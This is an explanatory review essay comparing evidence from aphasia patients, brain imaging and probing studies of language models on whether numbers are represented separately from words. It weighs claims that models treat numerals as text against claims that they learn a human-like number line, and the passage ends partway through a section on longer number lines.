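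The multiplication results do not fit the triple-code model well. The model links times tables to language, and in particular to the left angular gyrus, an area at the back of the parietal lobe. S.A. and P.R. had extensive damage there but could still multiply. S.O., a former university professor with advanced skills in mathematics, made the most multiplication errors even though his angular gyrus was intact. All three men were much faster with the tables that children learn at school than with the tables for 13, 15 and 18, so they probably still had some memorised facts. Varley and colleagues suggest that people might store these facts as patterns of digits rather than as words.

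The study doesn't establish how separate the mechanisms for language and arithmetic are. Adults may have one mechanism for the structure of sentences and another for the structure of arithmetic. Or they may have a single mechanism for both, which the men's injuries disconnected from language but not from numerals. Varley and colleagues consider both explanations, but scores like these can't show which is correct. *Differentiating core and co-opted mechanisms in calculation* (2013) raises a further possibility, that the brain reorganises calculation after the injury. If so, the patients would be a poorer guide to healthy brains.

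### Losing numbers and keeping language

A double dissociation also requires patients who lost mathematical skills but kept their language. Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described such patients in 1997, and *A distinct cortical network for mathematical knowledge in the human brain* (Amalric and Dehaene, 2019) cites them. Together with the three men in Varley's study, these patients are good evidence that adults can lose either ability without losing the other.

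Dementia can also damage one part of number knowledge and spare another. *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders*, a review, includes a patient with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what words mean. The patient had trouble recalling arithmetic facts but could still carry out arithmetic procedures. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* describes another person with semantic dementia, who had lost most arithmetic facts but still understood quantities and was outstanding at Sudoku. It also describes a patient with aphasia who could recall few facts but was excellent at deriving them, as someone might find 6 × 7 by adding 6 to 36. All three had impaired memory for arithmetic facts as well as impaired language, as the triple-code model predicts, but S.A. didn't show this pattern.

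Patients like S.A. are also unusual. Many people with aphasia have substantial difficulty with numbers, including counting and converting between numerals and number words, according to *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia*. In logopenic aphasia, a degenerative disease that makes it hard to find and repeat words, *Beyond language* found that calculation suffers most and number comprehension much less. If calculation doesn't need language, there must be another reason why the two so often fail together.

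Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, argue that strokes often impair both language and arithmetic because the relevant brain areas are close together. Both abilities depend more on the left hemisphere than the right, so a large lesion there will often damage both. They therefore give more weight to the exceptional patients who lose only one ability than to those who lose both. This is a good argument that calculation doesn't require language, but a weaker one that healthy people don't use language when they calculate, because they might use it by habit even if they could manage without it.

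### An area for numerals

The most direct evidence that the brain separates numbers from words comes from the visual system. In 2013, Jennifer Shum, Josef Parvizi and colleagues reported a small site in the inferior temporal gyrus, low on the side of the brain, that responded more to numerals than to letters, number words or meaningless characters of a similar shape. They found it with electrodes in the brains of seven people with epilepsy, according to TIME's *Your Brain on Math*. Stanford Medicine's *Scientists pinpoint brain's area for numeral recognition* (2013) estimates that the site has one to two million nerve cells.

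Researchers have had more difficulty finding the number form area with brain scans. *Investigating the visual number form area* (Merkley, Conrad and colleagues, 2019) describes the results as inconsistent. One earlier team, for instance, compared digits with letters and nonsense symbols and found a difference in the left angular gyrus instead. Air-filled bone near the site weakens the scanner's signal, which may explain some of the failures.

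The number form area doesn't seem to depend on seeing digits. In *A number-form area in the blind*, blind people identified symbols as numerals, letters or colours, and only one region of the cortex, in the right inferior temporal gyrus, was significantly more active for numerals. It was less than four voxels from the site Shum's team found in sighted people. The area's role may therefore come from its connections to other number areas rather than from the shapes of the digits.

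But this site separates two notations for the same number, "7" and "seven". The cortex around it does not divide them so sharply. Baek, Daitch and colleagues (2018), in *Neuronal Population Responses in the Human Ventral Temporal and Lateral Parietal Cortex*, note that the surrounding area is active for both digits and number words, and they used electrodes in eight people to compare its responses to the two during arithmetic. A language model's embeddings also keep "7" and "seven" apart, so a difference at this early stage would not by itself distinguish the brain from the model.

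### The language network during arithmetic

Another approach is to find a healthy person's language areas and test whether they respond to arithmetic. The position of these areas varies between people, so averaging many brains can mix their responses with those of neighbouring areas. Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues avoided this in 2011 by locating the areas separately in each participant. They had people read sentences and lists of made-up words, and counted an area as part of the language network if it responded more to the sentences. They then gave the same people other tasks, including arithmetic. As Fedorenko summarises the results in *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension*, none of the language areas responded to arithmetic except one in the left middle frontal gyrus.

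*Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area* helps to explain why earlier researchers had reported activity during calculation in Broca's area, a classical language region in the left frontal lobe. It found that part of Broca's area is selective for language, while another part belongs to the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that become more active during many kinds of difficult task. Averaging activity over the whole of Broca's area would combine the two.

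Simple sums might be a poor test of what mathematics requires, so Amalric and Dehaene (2016) used harder material in *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*. They scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 non-mathematicians of equal academic standing as they listened to short statements. The participants had four seconds to decide whether each statement was true, false or meaningless. One mathematical statement was "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant". Other statements concerned nature or history, such as the treatment of debtors in ancient Greece. The mathematicians judged 63% of the mathematical statements correctly and 65% of the rest.

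When the mathematicians thought about mathematics, activity rose in the intraparietal sulcus, the inferior temporal lobe and parts of the frontal lobe, on both sides of the brain. These areas also responded when participants did simple sums or looked at numerals. Thinking about general knowledge activated other areas, mainly in the temporal lobe and the angular gyrus. The language areas responded while the statements were playing, but no more strongly to the mathematical statements than to the others.

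The mathematical and nonmathematical statements were both made of spoken words, and few of the mathematical ones involved numbers. When Amalric and Dehaene removed those that referred even indirectly to a number, the brain activity hardly changed. They therefore found a division between mathematics and other subjects. This does not separate numbers from words, because a word such as "measure" can be part of the input to the mathematical areas.

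In a 2019 experiment, Amalric and Dehaene tested whether memorised mathematics relies on the brain's language areas. Fourteen mathematicians judged statements that included familiar identities, such as (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab. They took 0.88 seconds on average to judge the identities, less than for non-mathematical facts, so they had little time to calculate. If they had stored the identities as phrases, the identities should have activated mainly the language areas. Instead, they activated the same mathematical network as the other mathematical statements. The language areas responded more to geometry than to other branches of mathematics, but the sentences about geometry also had more complex grammar.

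This is evidence against a verbal store for memorised mathematics, but it concerns algebra and professional mathematicians. Most people learn that seven eights are fifty-six by reciting it as children, so they may well store it differently. Amalric and Dehaene mention earlier imaging in which practised multiplications activated the left angular gyrus, while subtraction activated the intraparietal sulcus.

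Kean and colleagues studied both brain scans and patients, although they tested logic rather than arithmetic. In one task, people saw one list of digits turn into another, for example 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to work out the rule. Some rules involved arithmetic, such as adding 2 to every number. In 17 healthy adults, the signal in the language network was 0.26 percentage points higher when they discovered a rule than when they applied a known one. By comparison, it was 1.55 percentage points higher when they read sentences than when they read made-up words. Harder syllogisms and harder shape puzzles did not significantly increase the signal.

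They then tested two men with severe aphasia, who were at or near chance on tests of grammar. One solved 19 of 25 rules and the other 39 of 40, which was comparable to healthy people their age. Both scored well above average on the puzzles with shapes. The man who solved 19 is called S.A., and his age and cause of injury match those of the S.A. in the 2005 study. If he is the same man, the two studies are not entirely independent evidence. Kean and colleagues acknowledge that two patients are very few, but severe aphasia is rare, and patients with milder aphasia might reason with what remains of their language network.

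### Separate from language, but perhaps not only for numbers

A brain area can be independent of language without being specialised for numbers. Kean and colleagues report that discovering rules strongly activated the multiple demand network, as arithmetic had in earlier studies. The mathematical areas that Amalric and Dehaene found also overlap with this network. Perhaps the brain has a language system and a general system for hard problems, including arithmetic.

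Amalric and Dehaene tried to rule out effort as the explanation. In their 2016 data, they compared the mathematical statements each person found easy with the general-knowledge statements the same person found hard. The mathematical areas were still more active for mathematics. In the 2019 experiment, activity in the intraparietal sulcus did not correlate significantly with accuracy or response time. Effort alone therefore doesn't explain the pattern. The same tissue could still serve other tasks that neither experiment included, and neurons tuned to number could lie among neurons that do something else. The evidence that the brain separates arithmetic from language is much stronger than the evidence that it has machinery that handles only numbers.

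### Where numbers and language interact

The best-known evidence that arithmetic draws on language comes from an experiment that Dehaene, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues published in 1999. They taught bilingual adults new sums in one of their languages and tested them in both. When the task required an exact answer, people were slower in the untrained language. When they only had to choose the closer of two approximate answers, changing the language made little difference. People seem to have learned the exact answers partly as words, but to have judged approximate size without depending on a particular language.

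The result fits the triple-code model, because a much-practised sum becomes a memorised fact like 7 × 8. It doesn't show that people solve new problems in words. S.A. and S.O. could solve new problems although their number words were unreliable. The two studies are compatible if language helps to store some answers and other brain areas work out the rest.

Grammar is a more surprising link, since arithmetic expressions and sentences both have parts that belong together. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) gives the examples "(cute cat) sleeps" and "cat (deeply sleeps)", which group their words the way (2 × 3) + 1 and 2 + (3 × 1) group their numbers. The paper cites a 2018 study by Nakai and Okanoya that found syntactic priming between the two domains, meaning that processing an item in one affects how people process a following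 item in the other when their structures match. If the structure of a sentence can influence how someone processes an expression, the two must have something in common.

This result is consistent with the patient studies if a single mechanism handles structure in both domains and S.A., S.O. and P.R. had lost only the connection from language to it. But it is hard to say where that mechanism could be. According to Kisako and colleagues, Maruyama and colleagues found in 2012 that nested arithmetic expressions mostly activate visual and parietal areas, rather than the language network. A 2009 study of logical formulas by Friedrich and Friederici found limited involvement of Broca's area. In 2016, Amalric and Dehaene saw a very small overlap between mathematics and sentences near Broca's area in images averaged over the group, but it was not significant in the more precise analysis of individuals.

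Priming could also arise without a shared mechanism for grammar. For example, someone who has just found the important group at the start of a sentence might also look for it at the start of the next expression. The priming would then come from attention, and the brain could still process the two structures separately.

### What the phrase can fairly mean

Shah and colleagues claim that numbers and words have "distinct neural representations". The evidence is strongest for the brain systems that adults use to calculate and to process language. Some people can still calculate after losing grammar, others lose mathematical skills but keep their language, and in healthy people most of the language network hardly responds to arithmetic. Children may still need language to acquire these abilities. Varley and colleagues point out that number words may help children learn numerical concepts, even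 if adults can later calculate without them.

The claim is less accurate if "numbers" includes number words. S.O. could write "14" but could rarely write the word for it, so losing words can mean losing number words too. Even for numerals, the site that Shum's team found only responds more strongly to one notation than to others. That is a much weaker division than the one between patients who can calculate and patients who can speak.

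Shah and colleagues gave their models numbers in three formats, two of which were number words. According to the triple-code model, the brain first represents number words in a verbal code, then converts them into a quantity. A language model that first treated "seven" as a word and derived its value in later layers would resemble the brain in this respect.

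## The view that language models treat numbers as text

A language model learns about "785" the same way it learns about "river", by predicting texts that contain the token. According to one view, the model learns only how people write numerals and which words they put near them, and it has nothing that works like a quantity. If so, the model should represent 785 as more similar to 685, which shares two of its digits, than to 791, which is much closer in value.

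A model does need to know numerals as strings, because many of them are labels, such as the emergency number 911. In *Numeracy for Language Models*, Spithourakis and Riedel (2018) found others in scientific papers, such as NGC 6334, an entry in a catalogue of astronomical objects. It hardly matters that 6334 is larger than 2366, the number of another entry, but a model that gets one digit wrong names a different object.

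The standard training method also gives no credit for predicting a number close to the correct one. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose that token is "2". A model that gives 20% to "2" and 80% to "1" has a loss of −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If it puts the 80% on "9" instead, the loss is the same. *From Pixels to Feelings* (2025) uses the same three digits to explain why language models are insensitive to numerical values. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) makes the same criticism and proposes a loss that takes numerical distance into account.

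*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the token 10 has "no guaranteed geometric relationship to 11 or 9". Training can still produce one. Heights of 175 and 176 centimetres appear in similar sentences, so a model can lower its loss over many texts by giving the two numerals similar vectors. A model can learn numerical order this way even though no single prediction rewards it. Only measurements of trained models can show how much of that order they learn.

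### Early tests of number embeddings

Spithourakis and Riedel criticized language models for handling numerals much like other words. They compared an ordinary model, which picks the next token from one list of words and numerals, with a model that first decides between "word" and "numeral" and then picks from a separate list for that type. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between. Separate lists cut the perplexity for numerals from about 58,000 to 500 in clinical records and from 3.5 million to 550 in scientific papers.

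Nearly all of this gain came from numerals outside the models' vocabularies, which held only the 1,000 or 5,000 most common tokens. Without an adjustment for those numerals, the two models scored 12.0 and 11.8 on the clinical records. Current tokenisers can build any numeral from smaller pieces, so the gain is weak evidence about current models.

Spithourakis and Riedel also observed that the ordinary model's output vectors for numerals all closely resembled one another, which is more relevant to the 2023 claim. They explain that words and numerals shared one space, and that making the numerals similar kept them apart from words. So even a small model from 2018, with no special treatment of numerals in its output, had learned to separate them from words as a group.

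A year later, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, tested whether embeddings contain a number's value. They trained probes on 80% of the integers in a range and tested them on the rest. The probes could read values up to 1,000 accurately from GloVe and from word2vec, a similar set of word embeddings, but did worse with BERT. Given BERT's vectors for five numbers between 0 and 9,999, a probe identified the largest 52% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Wallace and colleagues suspected that the cause was BERT's tokeniser, which can split two similar numbers very differently.

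Reading a number's value from a vector is weaker evidence than it seems that a model represents quantity, because decimal notation already encodes value. If a vector only listed the digits of 785, a linear probe could still compute 7 × 100 + 8 × 10 + 5. Wallace and colleagues found that even an untrained network did surprisingly well if it could read the characters of a numeral. But access to digits can't explain why a probe can also read values from GloVe and word2vec vectors. Those models have one vector for each numeral and never see its digits, so they must have learned magnitude from the surrounding words.

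Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Numeracy in Word Embeddings*, measured how precise this knowledge was. They checked 11 published sets of embeddings, using questions like these:

| Question | Share of tests passed | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Is 3 closer to 4 than to 1,000,000? | 82–96% | 50% |
| Is 3 closer to 4 than to 5? | 52–63% | 50% |
| Is 4 the closest of all numbers to 3? | 3–18% | near 0 |
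| Is "three" the closest of all number words to 3? | 0–2% | about 1% or less |

The embeddings separated small numbers from huge ones but were poor at ordering neighbouring numbers, and they barely connected numerals with number words. Naik and colleagues suggest that people use small and large numbers in different contexts. In Wikipedia, the numbers from 1 to 10 often come before "July" or a percent sign, while numbers above 500 often come before "election" or "census". These contexts can help separate 3 from a million, but they are little help in separating 3, 4 and 5.

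### Similarity ratings from six models

Marjieh and colleagues studied this question in much larger models, all from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral-8x22B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They asked each model to rate the similarity of two numbers on a scale from 0 to 1. They did this for every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 in both orders, which took a million questions per model.

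They then tried to predict the ratings from two distances. Edit distance, the fewest single-character changes that turn one string into another, measures how differently people write two numbers. The other distance depends on value:

d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|)

The exponential undoes the logarithm, so exp(−|log x − log y|) is the smaller number divided by the larger, and the distance is 1 − smaller/larger. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers first add 0.0001 to every number, which makes almost no difference to the other results. For 785 and 791, the distance is 1 − 785/791, or about 0.008. For 785 and 685, it is 1 − 685/785, or about 0.127, nearly 17 times as far. Edit distance gives the opposite order, because changing 785 to 685 takes one edit and changing it to 791 takes two.

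Marjieh and colleagues turned each distance into a similarity by dividing it by the largest distance of its kind in the range and subtracting the result from 1. The largest edit distance is 3, and the largest numerical distance is almost exactly 1.

| Pair | Edit distance | String similarity | Numerical distance | Numerical similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 785 and 791 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.008 | 0.99 |
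| 785 and 685 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.127 | 0.87 |
| 99 and 100 | 3 | 0.00 | 0.010 | 0.99 |

The last step was a regression, which finds the weights β and γ that make this formula fit the ratings best:

rating = α + β × (string similarity) + γ × (numerical similarity)

The researchers repeated the experiment with each number inside int( ) or str( ), which programmers use to mark a value as an integer or a string of text. The shares of variance below are averages over the six models.

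| Prompt | Both similarities | Numerical alone | String alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers | 73% | 61% | 21% |
| int( ) | 72% | 65% | 16% |
| str( ) | 62% | 41% | 31% |

With plain numbers, adding string similarity to numerical similarity raised the share of variation explained in the ratings by 12 percentage points, while adding numerical similarity to string similarity raised it by 51. The two prompts shifted the ratings in the expected directions, but neither eliminated the effect of the weaker kind of similarity. Even when str( ) marked numbers such as 785 as text, numerical similarity explained more of the variation than string similarity did.

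The averages combine very different results from individual models. With plain numbers, numerical similarity alone explained 78% of the variance for Llama 3.1 70B, and string similarity 11%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 43% and 36%.

The question may have been ambiguous, since a person could also call 785 and 685 similar because they look alike. The researchers therefore asked GPT-4o how "close" the numbers were instead. Its ratings moved towards the int( ) pattern, but spelling still had some effect, especially among larger numbers. The researchers did not collect ratings from people, so the experiment can't show whether people would mix value and spelling in the same way.

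Marjieh and colleagues also wrote the numbers in base 4 and base 8 for three of the models. In base 4, each place is worth four times the place to its right, so 33 means 15 and 100 means 16. The two numbers are adjacent in value but share no digits. String similarity mattered in every base, and in base 4 it overtook numerical similarity in GPT-4o (43% against 30%) and Llama 3.1 70B (37% against 34%).

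The researchers took this as a sign that the models rely on edit distance in general, not just for ordinary numerals. But base 4 also makes the values harder to work out. A model that can't easily convert 33 in base 4 to 15 has little besides the digits to compare, so the models may rely on spelling in base 4 only because they can't work out the values. That would not explain why GPT-4o's ratings depended so much on spelling in base 10.

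### Spelling inside a single token

The string component may come from the tokeniser, because a model that reads 785 and 685 one digit at a time receives the same second and third tokens for both. Marjieh and colleagues tried to rule this out by using only integers up to 999, each of which, they write, is a single token in all six models. That claim may be wrong for Mixtral, since Cacioli reports that a related model, Mistral-7B, uses more tokens for 10 than for 9.

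Llama 3.1 encodes 785 as a single token, whose row in the embedding table starts out with no connection to the rows for 7, 8 and 5, or to the row for 685. If Llama rates 785 and 685 as similar because of their digits, it must have learned from text how each token is spelled in digits. The model has then learned the string component of numerals, just as it has learned their value.

To look for both components inside a model, Marjieh and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token before it gave its rating. One probe predicted the numerical distance between the two numbers, and the other predicted their edit distance. The researchers tried every layer, chose layer 25, and tested the probes on 250,000 pairs.

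| | Correlation with numerical distance | Correlation with edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for numerical distance | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Probe for edit distance | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Numerical distance itself | 1 | 0.27 |

Numbers with similar values often share digits, so even a probe that read numerical distance perfectly would correlate at 0.27 with edit distance (bottom row). The actual probe reached 0.39, so its output also reflected some spelling. The probe for edit distance was less accurate, and its output reflected numerical distance much more than the first probe's output reflected spelling. In this model, value was therefore easier to read than spelling, and a linear probe could not fully separate the two.

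These probes do not show that Llama uses either distance to produce its ratings. Marjieh and colleagues leave open whether changing the hidden states could make a model switch from one way of reading a number to the other. They did find that the mixture can affect decisions. When they asked for the test tube with the concentration closest to a required one, some models picked a number with similar digits over one with a similar value.

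### Jumps at 10 and 100

If a model represented numbers only by value, the step from 9 to 10 would be much like the steps from 8 to 9 and from 10 to 11. Cacioli tested this in six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters: two versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-3.5-mini. The numbers appeared in sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed". Cacioli compared the distances between the models' hidden states with two matrices of predicted distances. One was purely logarithmic, and the other added 1 whenever two numbers lay on opposite sides of a boundary, such as the one between 9 and 10.

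Adding a jump at 10 improved the fit in all six models, at every middle layer in the main analysis. To check whether a jump anywhere in the middle of the range would have done the same, Cacioli tried boundaries at 15 and 150, where the number of digits doesn't change. Cacioli also tested temperatures, with a boundary at about 22 °C, where English speakers might switch from "cold" to "hot".

| Position of the jump | Numbers tested | Average gain in correlation, across the six models |
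|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 to 20 | 0.02 to 0.09 |
| 15 | 11 to 19 | below 0 in all six |
| 100 | 70 to 130 | 0.16 to 0.48 |
| 150 | 130 to 170 | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| 22 °C | −20 to 100 °C | below 0 in all six |

The distance from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average distance between neighbouring numbers elsewhere in the range, depending on the model. At 15, the ratio was between 0.92 and 1.07. Cacioli concludes that the models' hidden states reflect the written form of numbers, and that a difference in meaning, such as between hot and cold, does not produce a jump by itself. The temperature result is weak support for the second conclusion, because there is no agreed point at which cold ends. Cacioli accepts that a category with a clearer boundary might give a different result.

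The much larger gain at 100 does not necessarily mean a larger jump. The logarithmic distance from 70 to 130 is only 0.62, compared with 1.61 from 4 to 20, so a jump of the same size would stand out much more at 100. The matrices also fit less well there. In Mistral, the best correlation was 0.32 even with the jump.

Llama 3 shows that the jump doesn't require an increase in the number of tokens, though an increase may strengthen it. In Gemma and Qwen, 9 is one token and 10 is two, so the jump could reflect the extra token. Llama 3 has a single token for each, yet its hidden states still jump. Its gain at 100 was 0.32, larger than that of Gemma, Mistral or Qwen. Cacioli writes in one passage that the number of tokens increases at 100 in all the models, but this can't be right for Llama 3, whose tokeniser has a single token for every numeral of up to three digits.

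Cacioli attributes what remains to the change in written form, such as the extra character in 10. This is less plausible for Llama, which receives a token's index in the vocabulary and never its characters. Llama could have learned from text that 10 has two digits, as it seems to have learned which digits 785 contains. But it could also have learned that people use one-digit and two-digit numbers differently. Many style guides tell writers to spell out numbers below 10 and use numerals from 10 upwards, so the numeral 9 appears in different contexts from the numeral 10. Similarly, 100 is a round number that people use for percentages and rough estimates. The controls at 15 and 150 don't rule out an effect of usage, because usage doesn't change in these ways at either number.

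Cacioli also replaced the numbers with 17 invented words, such as "glorp" and "blicket". When a preamble gave the words an order, the models' hidden states followed it, and adding a jump gave a gain of no more than 0.02. An ordered list therefore does not produce much of a jump on its own. The experiment removed both the written form of real numerals and their history of use, so it cannot separate the effects of the two.

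A jump at 10 would not by itself make a model unlike a person, because people who understand quantity are also affected by how numerals are written. Cacioli cites a 1981 finding by Hinrichs, Yurko and Hu that people's response times change abruptly at the boundaries between decades when they compare two-digit numbers. In 2001, Nuerk, Weger and Willmes showed that people process the tens and the units partly separately. For example, people take longer to compare 47 with 62 than 42 with 57, although both pairs differ by 15, because the smaller number, 47, has the larger units digit.

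Despite the jump, four of the six models picked the larger number at least 99.9% of the time, and they were somewhat more confident when the two numbers lay on opposite sides of a boundary. Cacioli then pushed Llama's hidden states along the direction that separates numbers below 10 from the rest. At layer 5, this changed the model's confidence by 0.62, compared with 0.009 for random directions. At layer 16, where the jump was much clearer, the change was only 0.02. So in Llama, the only model Cacioli tested this way, the jump is not clearest at the layer where it affects the answer most.

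### The charge of noise

Some of the strongest criticism of number representations comes from work on embedding models. These are language models trained further to turn a whole text into one vector, so that a search engine can find texts with similar meanings. Davies, Nzoyem and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, examined seven embedding models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI. They reasoned that the vectors for a set of numbers should vary mainly in one direction, because numerical value has only one dimension.

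Linear models recovered the values of decimals between 0 and 1 almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.95. But the main direction of variation accounted for only 3% to 36% of the variance, depending on the model and the number of decimal places. Davies and colleagues regard most of the rest as noise. When they included negative integers, the main direction mostly separated negative from positive numbers, so −1 and 1 fell into different groups despite being close in value.

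The effect of extra decimal places is good evidence that spelling matters. The fifteenth decimal place makes the string longer but hardly changes the number's value. In Google's model, the share of variance along the main direction fell from 20% to 3% as the researchers added decimal places, which would not happen if the model represented only value.

"Noise" is a less convincing description of everything else. A model may need to represent whether a number is even, ends in 0 or is likely to be a year, and each of these adds variation unrelated to magnitude. Other researchers have also found periodic features, which vary as waves with a number's value. Davies and colleagues count these as noise too, but they help to identify a number exactly. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues used such patterns to decode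 values from the embeddings of several language models with near-perfect accuracy.

The human brain might fail the same test. In the scans by Valério's team, magnitude was only the second-strongest component of the brain's response to numbers. The comparison is rough, because brain scans contain random measurement error and a model's vectors do not. But few people would conclude from those scans that the brain does not represent magnitude.

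More recent work shows a stronger influence of spelling in embedding models. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 of them on phrases such as "5 meters" and "8 meters". In both of the models examined most closely, the vector for 2.5 metres was more similar to the one for 7.5 metres than to the one for 3 metres, presumably because 2.5 and 7.5 both contain a decimal point and a 5. Given one measurement and two others to compare with it, the models gave the nearer one the more similar vector 68% of the time on average, and the best model did so 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

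For most of the models, similarity between vectors correlated more strongly with the characters in the phrases than with the values. In Google's EmbeddingGemma, the correlations were 0.52 for characters and 0.03 for values. Larger models did no better than small ones. Naik and colleagues had found the link between numerals and number words missing in 2019, and it was still unreliable in these models. One Qwen model, for instance, gave "nine liters" a low similarity to every quantity in digits, including "9 liters".

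Opitz and Michail also tested whether the vectors encoded the values in a way that cosine similarity did not detect. They trained a linear model to weight the entries of the vectors differently, but this raised the average rank correlation only from 0.33 to 0.36. Such a low correlation is a serious problem for anyone who uses these models to search for measurements. It is weaker evidence about language models in general, because embedding models learn to give similar vectors to texts on the same subject, and two such texts can contain different quantities. This training may weaken a representation of magnitude that the original model had.

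### A blend rather than an absence

Marjieh's data rule out the claim that models represent numerals only as strings. Numerical distance explained 61% of the variance in the ratings. If the ratings had depended on edit distance alone, numerical distance could have explained only about 7%, the square of the 0.27 correlation between the two distances. A measure based on the ratio of the numbers also fitted the ratings much better than one based on their difference, as it would if the models had something like a logarithmic number line.

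The string component is just as real, since it appeared in all six models and persisted through every change of prompt. Whether it is a defect depends on the task. *DEL* (2026) uses Marjieh's finding to argue against training methods that penalise a wrong digit by its numerical distance from the right one. Digits are not only values on a number line, so training a model to treat them that way may conflict with what it has learned. This argument is reasonable for phone numbers and catalogue entries, where it doesn't matter that 785 and 786 are close in value. For a dose or a concentration, a model would do better to ignore how the number is written, and results with the int( ) prompt show that models can only partly do this.

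Representing numbers partly as strings also differs from representing them like words. "House" and "mouse" differ by one letter, but a model that treated them as similar for that reason would predict text poorly. The spelling of most words reveals little about their meaning, whereas every digit in a numeral contributes to its value, and digits in the same place contribute in the same way. A model that has learned which numerals share digits has therefore learned something about the number system that has no real equivalent in ordinary vocabulary. So even the evidence that models treat numbers as text does not support Shah and colleagues' claim that models "do not differentially represent numbers".

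## The view that language models learn a human-like number line

Shah and colleagues propose that the mental number line is "latent in the statistical structure of the linguistic environment". If so, a system trained on enough text could learn to put numbers in order and space larger ones more closely, without being designed to. They conclude that this reduces the need to assume the brain has pre-programmed circuitry for magnitude.

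Experiments on models can support only part of this view. If a model learns a number line from text, then text is enough to learn one. People may still get theirs some other way, as monkeys, whose neurons follow a similar compressed scale, certainly do. Even the claim about models has been hard to test, because several kinds of order in a model's vectors can look like a number line.

### Three human effects in six small models

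Shah and colleagues looked for the distance, size and ratio effects in every layer of their six models, treating a high similarity between two numbers as a slow comparison. For each effect, they fitted a curve to the similarities and calculated R², the share of the variation the curve explains. They also used multidimensional scaling to place the numbers 1 to 9 on a line so that the distances between them matched the model's similarities as closely as possible. They then correlated these positions with the numbers' logarithms.

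| Measure | All formats | Numerals | Number words, lower case | Number words, capitalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance effect (R²) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Size effect (R²) | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Ratio effect (R²) | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Correlation with a logarithmic line | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

Shah and colleagues got high distance scores by averaging the similarities before fitting the line. They replaced the eight pairs that differ by 1 with a single point, the seven pairs that differ by 2 with another, and so on, which left eight points. Averaging removes most of the scatter, so an R² of 0.95 describes how well distance predicts the averages, not the similarity of any particular pair.

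Averaging causes a worse problem in the test for the size effect. The effect concerns pairs that are equally far apart, but Shah and colleagues averaged all pairs with the same smaller number. When the smaller number is 1, the other ranges from 2 to 9, so the average difference is 4.5. When it is 8, the only pair is 8 and 9, with a difference of 1. Pairs with a larger minimum are therefore closer together on average, and a distance effect alone will make them look more similar.

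A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that similarity falls in proportion to the gap between two numbers on an imagined line. Putting two such lines through the same procedure gives these scores:

| Imagined line | R² for distance | R² for size |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Logarithmic | 0.99 | 0.88 |

The evenly spaced line has no size effect, yet it gets a perfect score. High scores on these two tests are good evidence that numbers close in value have similar vectors, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the larger numbers are crowded together.

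The ratio effect combines distance and size, but it did not provide that evidence. When Shah and colleagues examined how the three scores varied from layer to layer, the ratio scores followed the distance scores, and the size scores added nothing significant. The distance effect also weakened slightly in the later layers while the size effect grew stronger. If one compressed line produced both effects, they should have changed together.

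Multidimensional scaling tests the line's shape most directly, but its results are the weakest. A correlation of 0.56 leaves more than two thirds of the variation unexplained, and any rough ordering from small to large would produce a positive correlation. GPT-2 did best, with a correlation of 0.83 for numerals, while BERT's last layer had a correlation of −0.24.

Two numbers, 9 and 2, were clearly out of place. When the numbers were written as numerals, the average error in position was 0.24 for 9 and 0.13 for 2, while no other number exceeded 0.11. In GPT-2, 9 lay very far from 8, although the gap between them should be the smallest on a logarithmic line. Shah and colleagues point out that 2 has a special status even in languages with very few number words, and that shops favor prices ending in 9. If these facts about how people use numbers explain the errors, a model that learns from text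 picks up habits of use along with magnitude, and there is no reason to expect the two to stay separate.

Larger versions of the six models, with about three times as many parameters, were no more human-like. Their mean scores were 0.93 for distance, 0.60 for size and 0.73 for ratio, and the correlation with a logarithmic line was 0.53. Shah and colleagues write that they are not suggesting that models process numbers as people do, and none of their models had to compare two numbers.

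### Longer number lines and random letters

The crowding of large numbers should be easier to see over a wider range of numbers. AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, searched for a number line in the hidden states of six models with up to 8 billion parameters. They reduced each hidden state to a single coordinate in two ways, using either principal component analysis, which ignores the numbers' values, or partial least squares, which uses the values to find the direction that tracks them best.

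They then measured how well the resulting line kept the numbers in order (ρ, where 1 is perfect order) and how the spacing changed as the numbers grew (β). A β of about 1 means roughly logarithmic spacing, a lower value means stronger compression, and a higher value means more even spacing.

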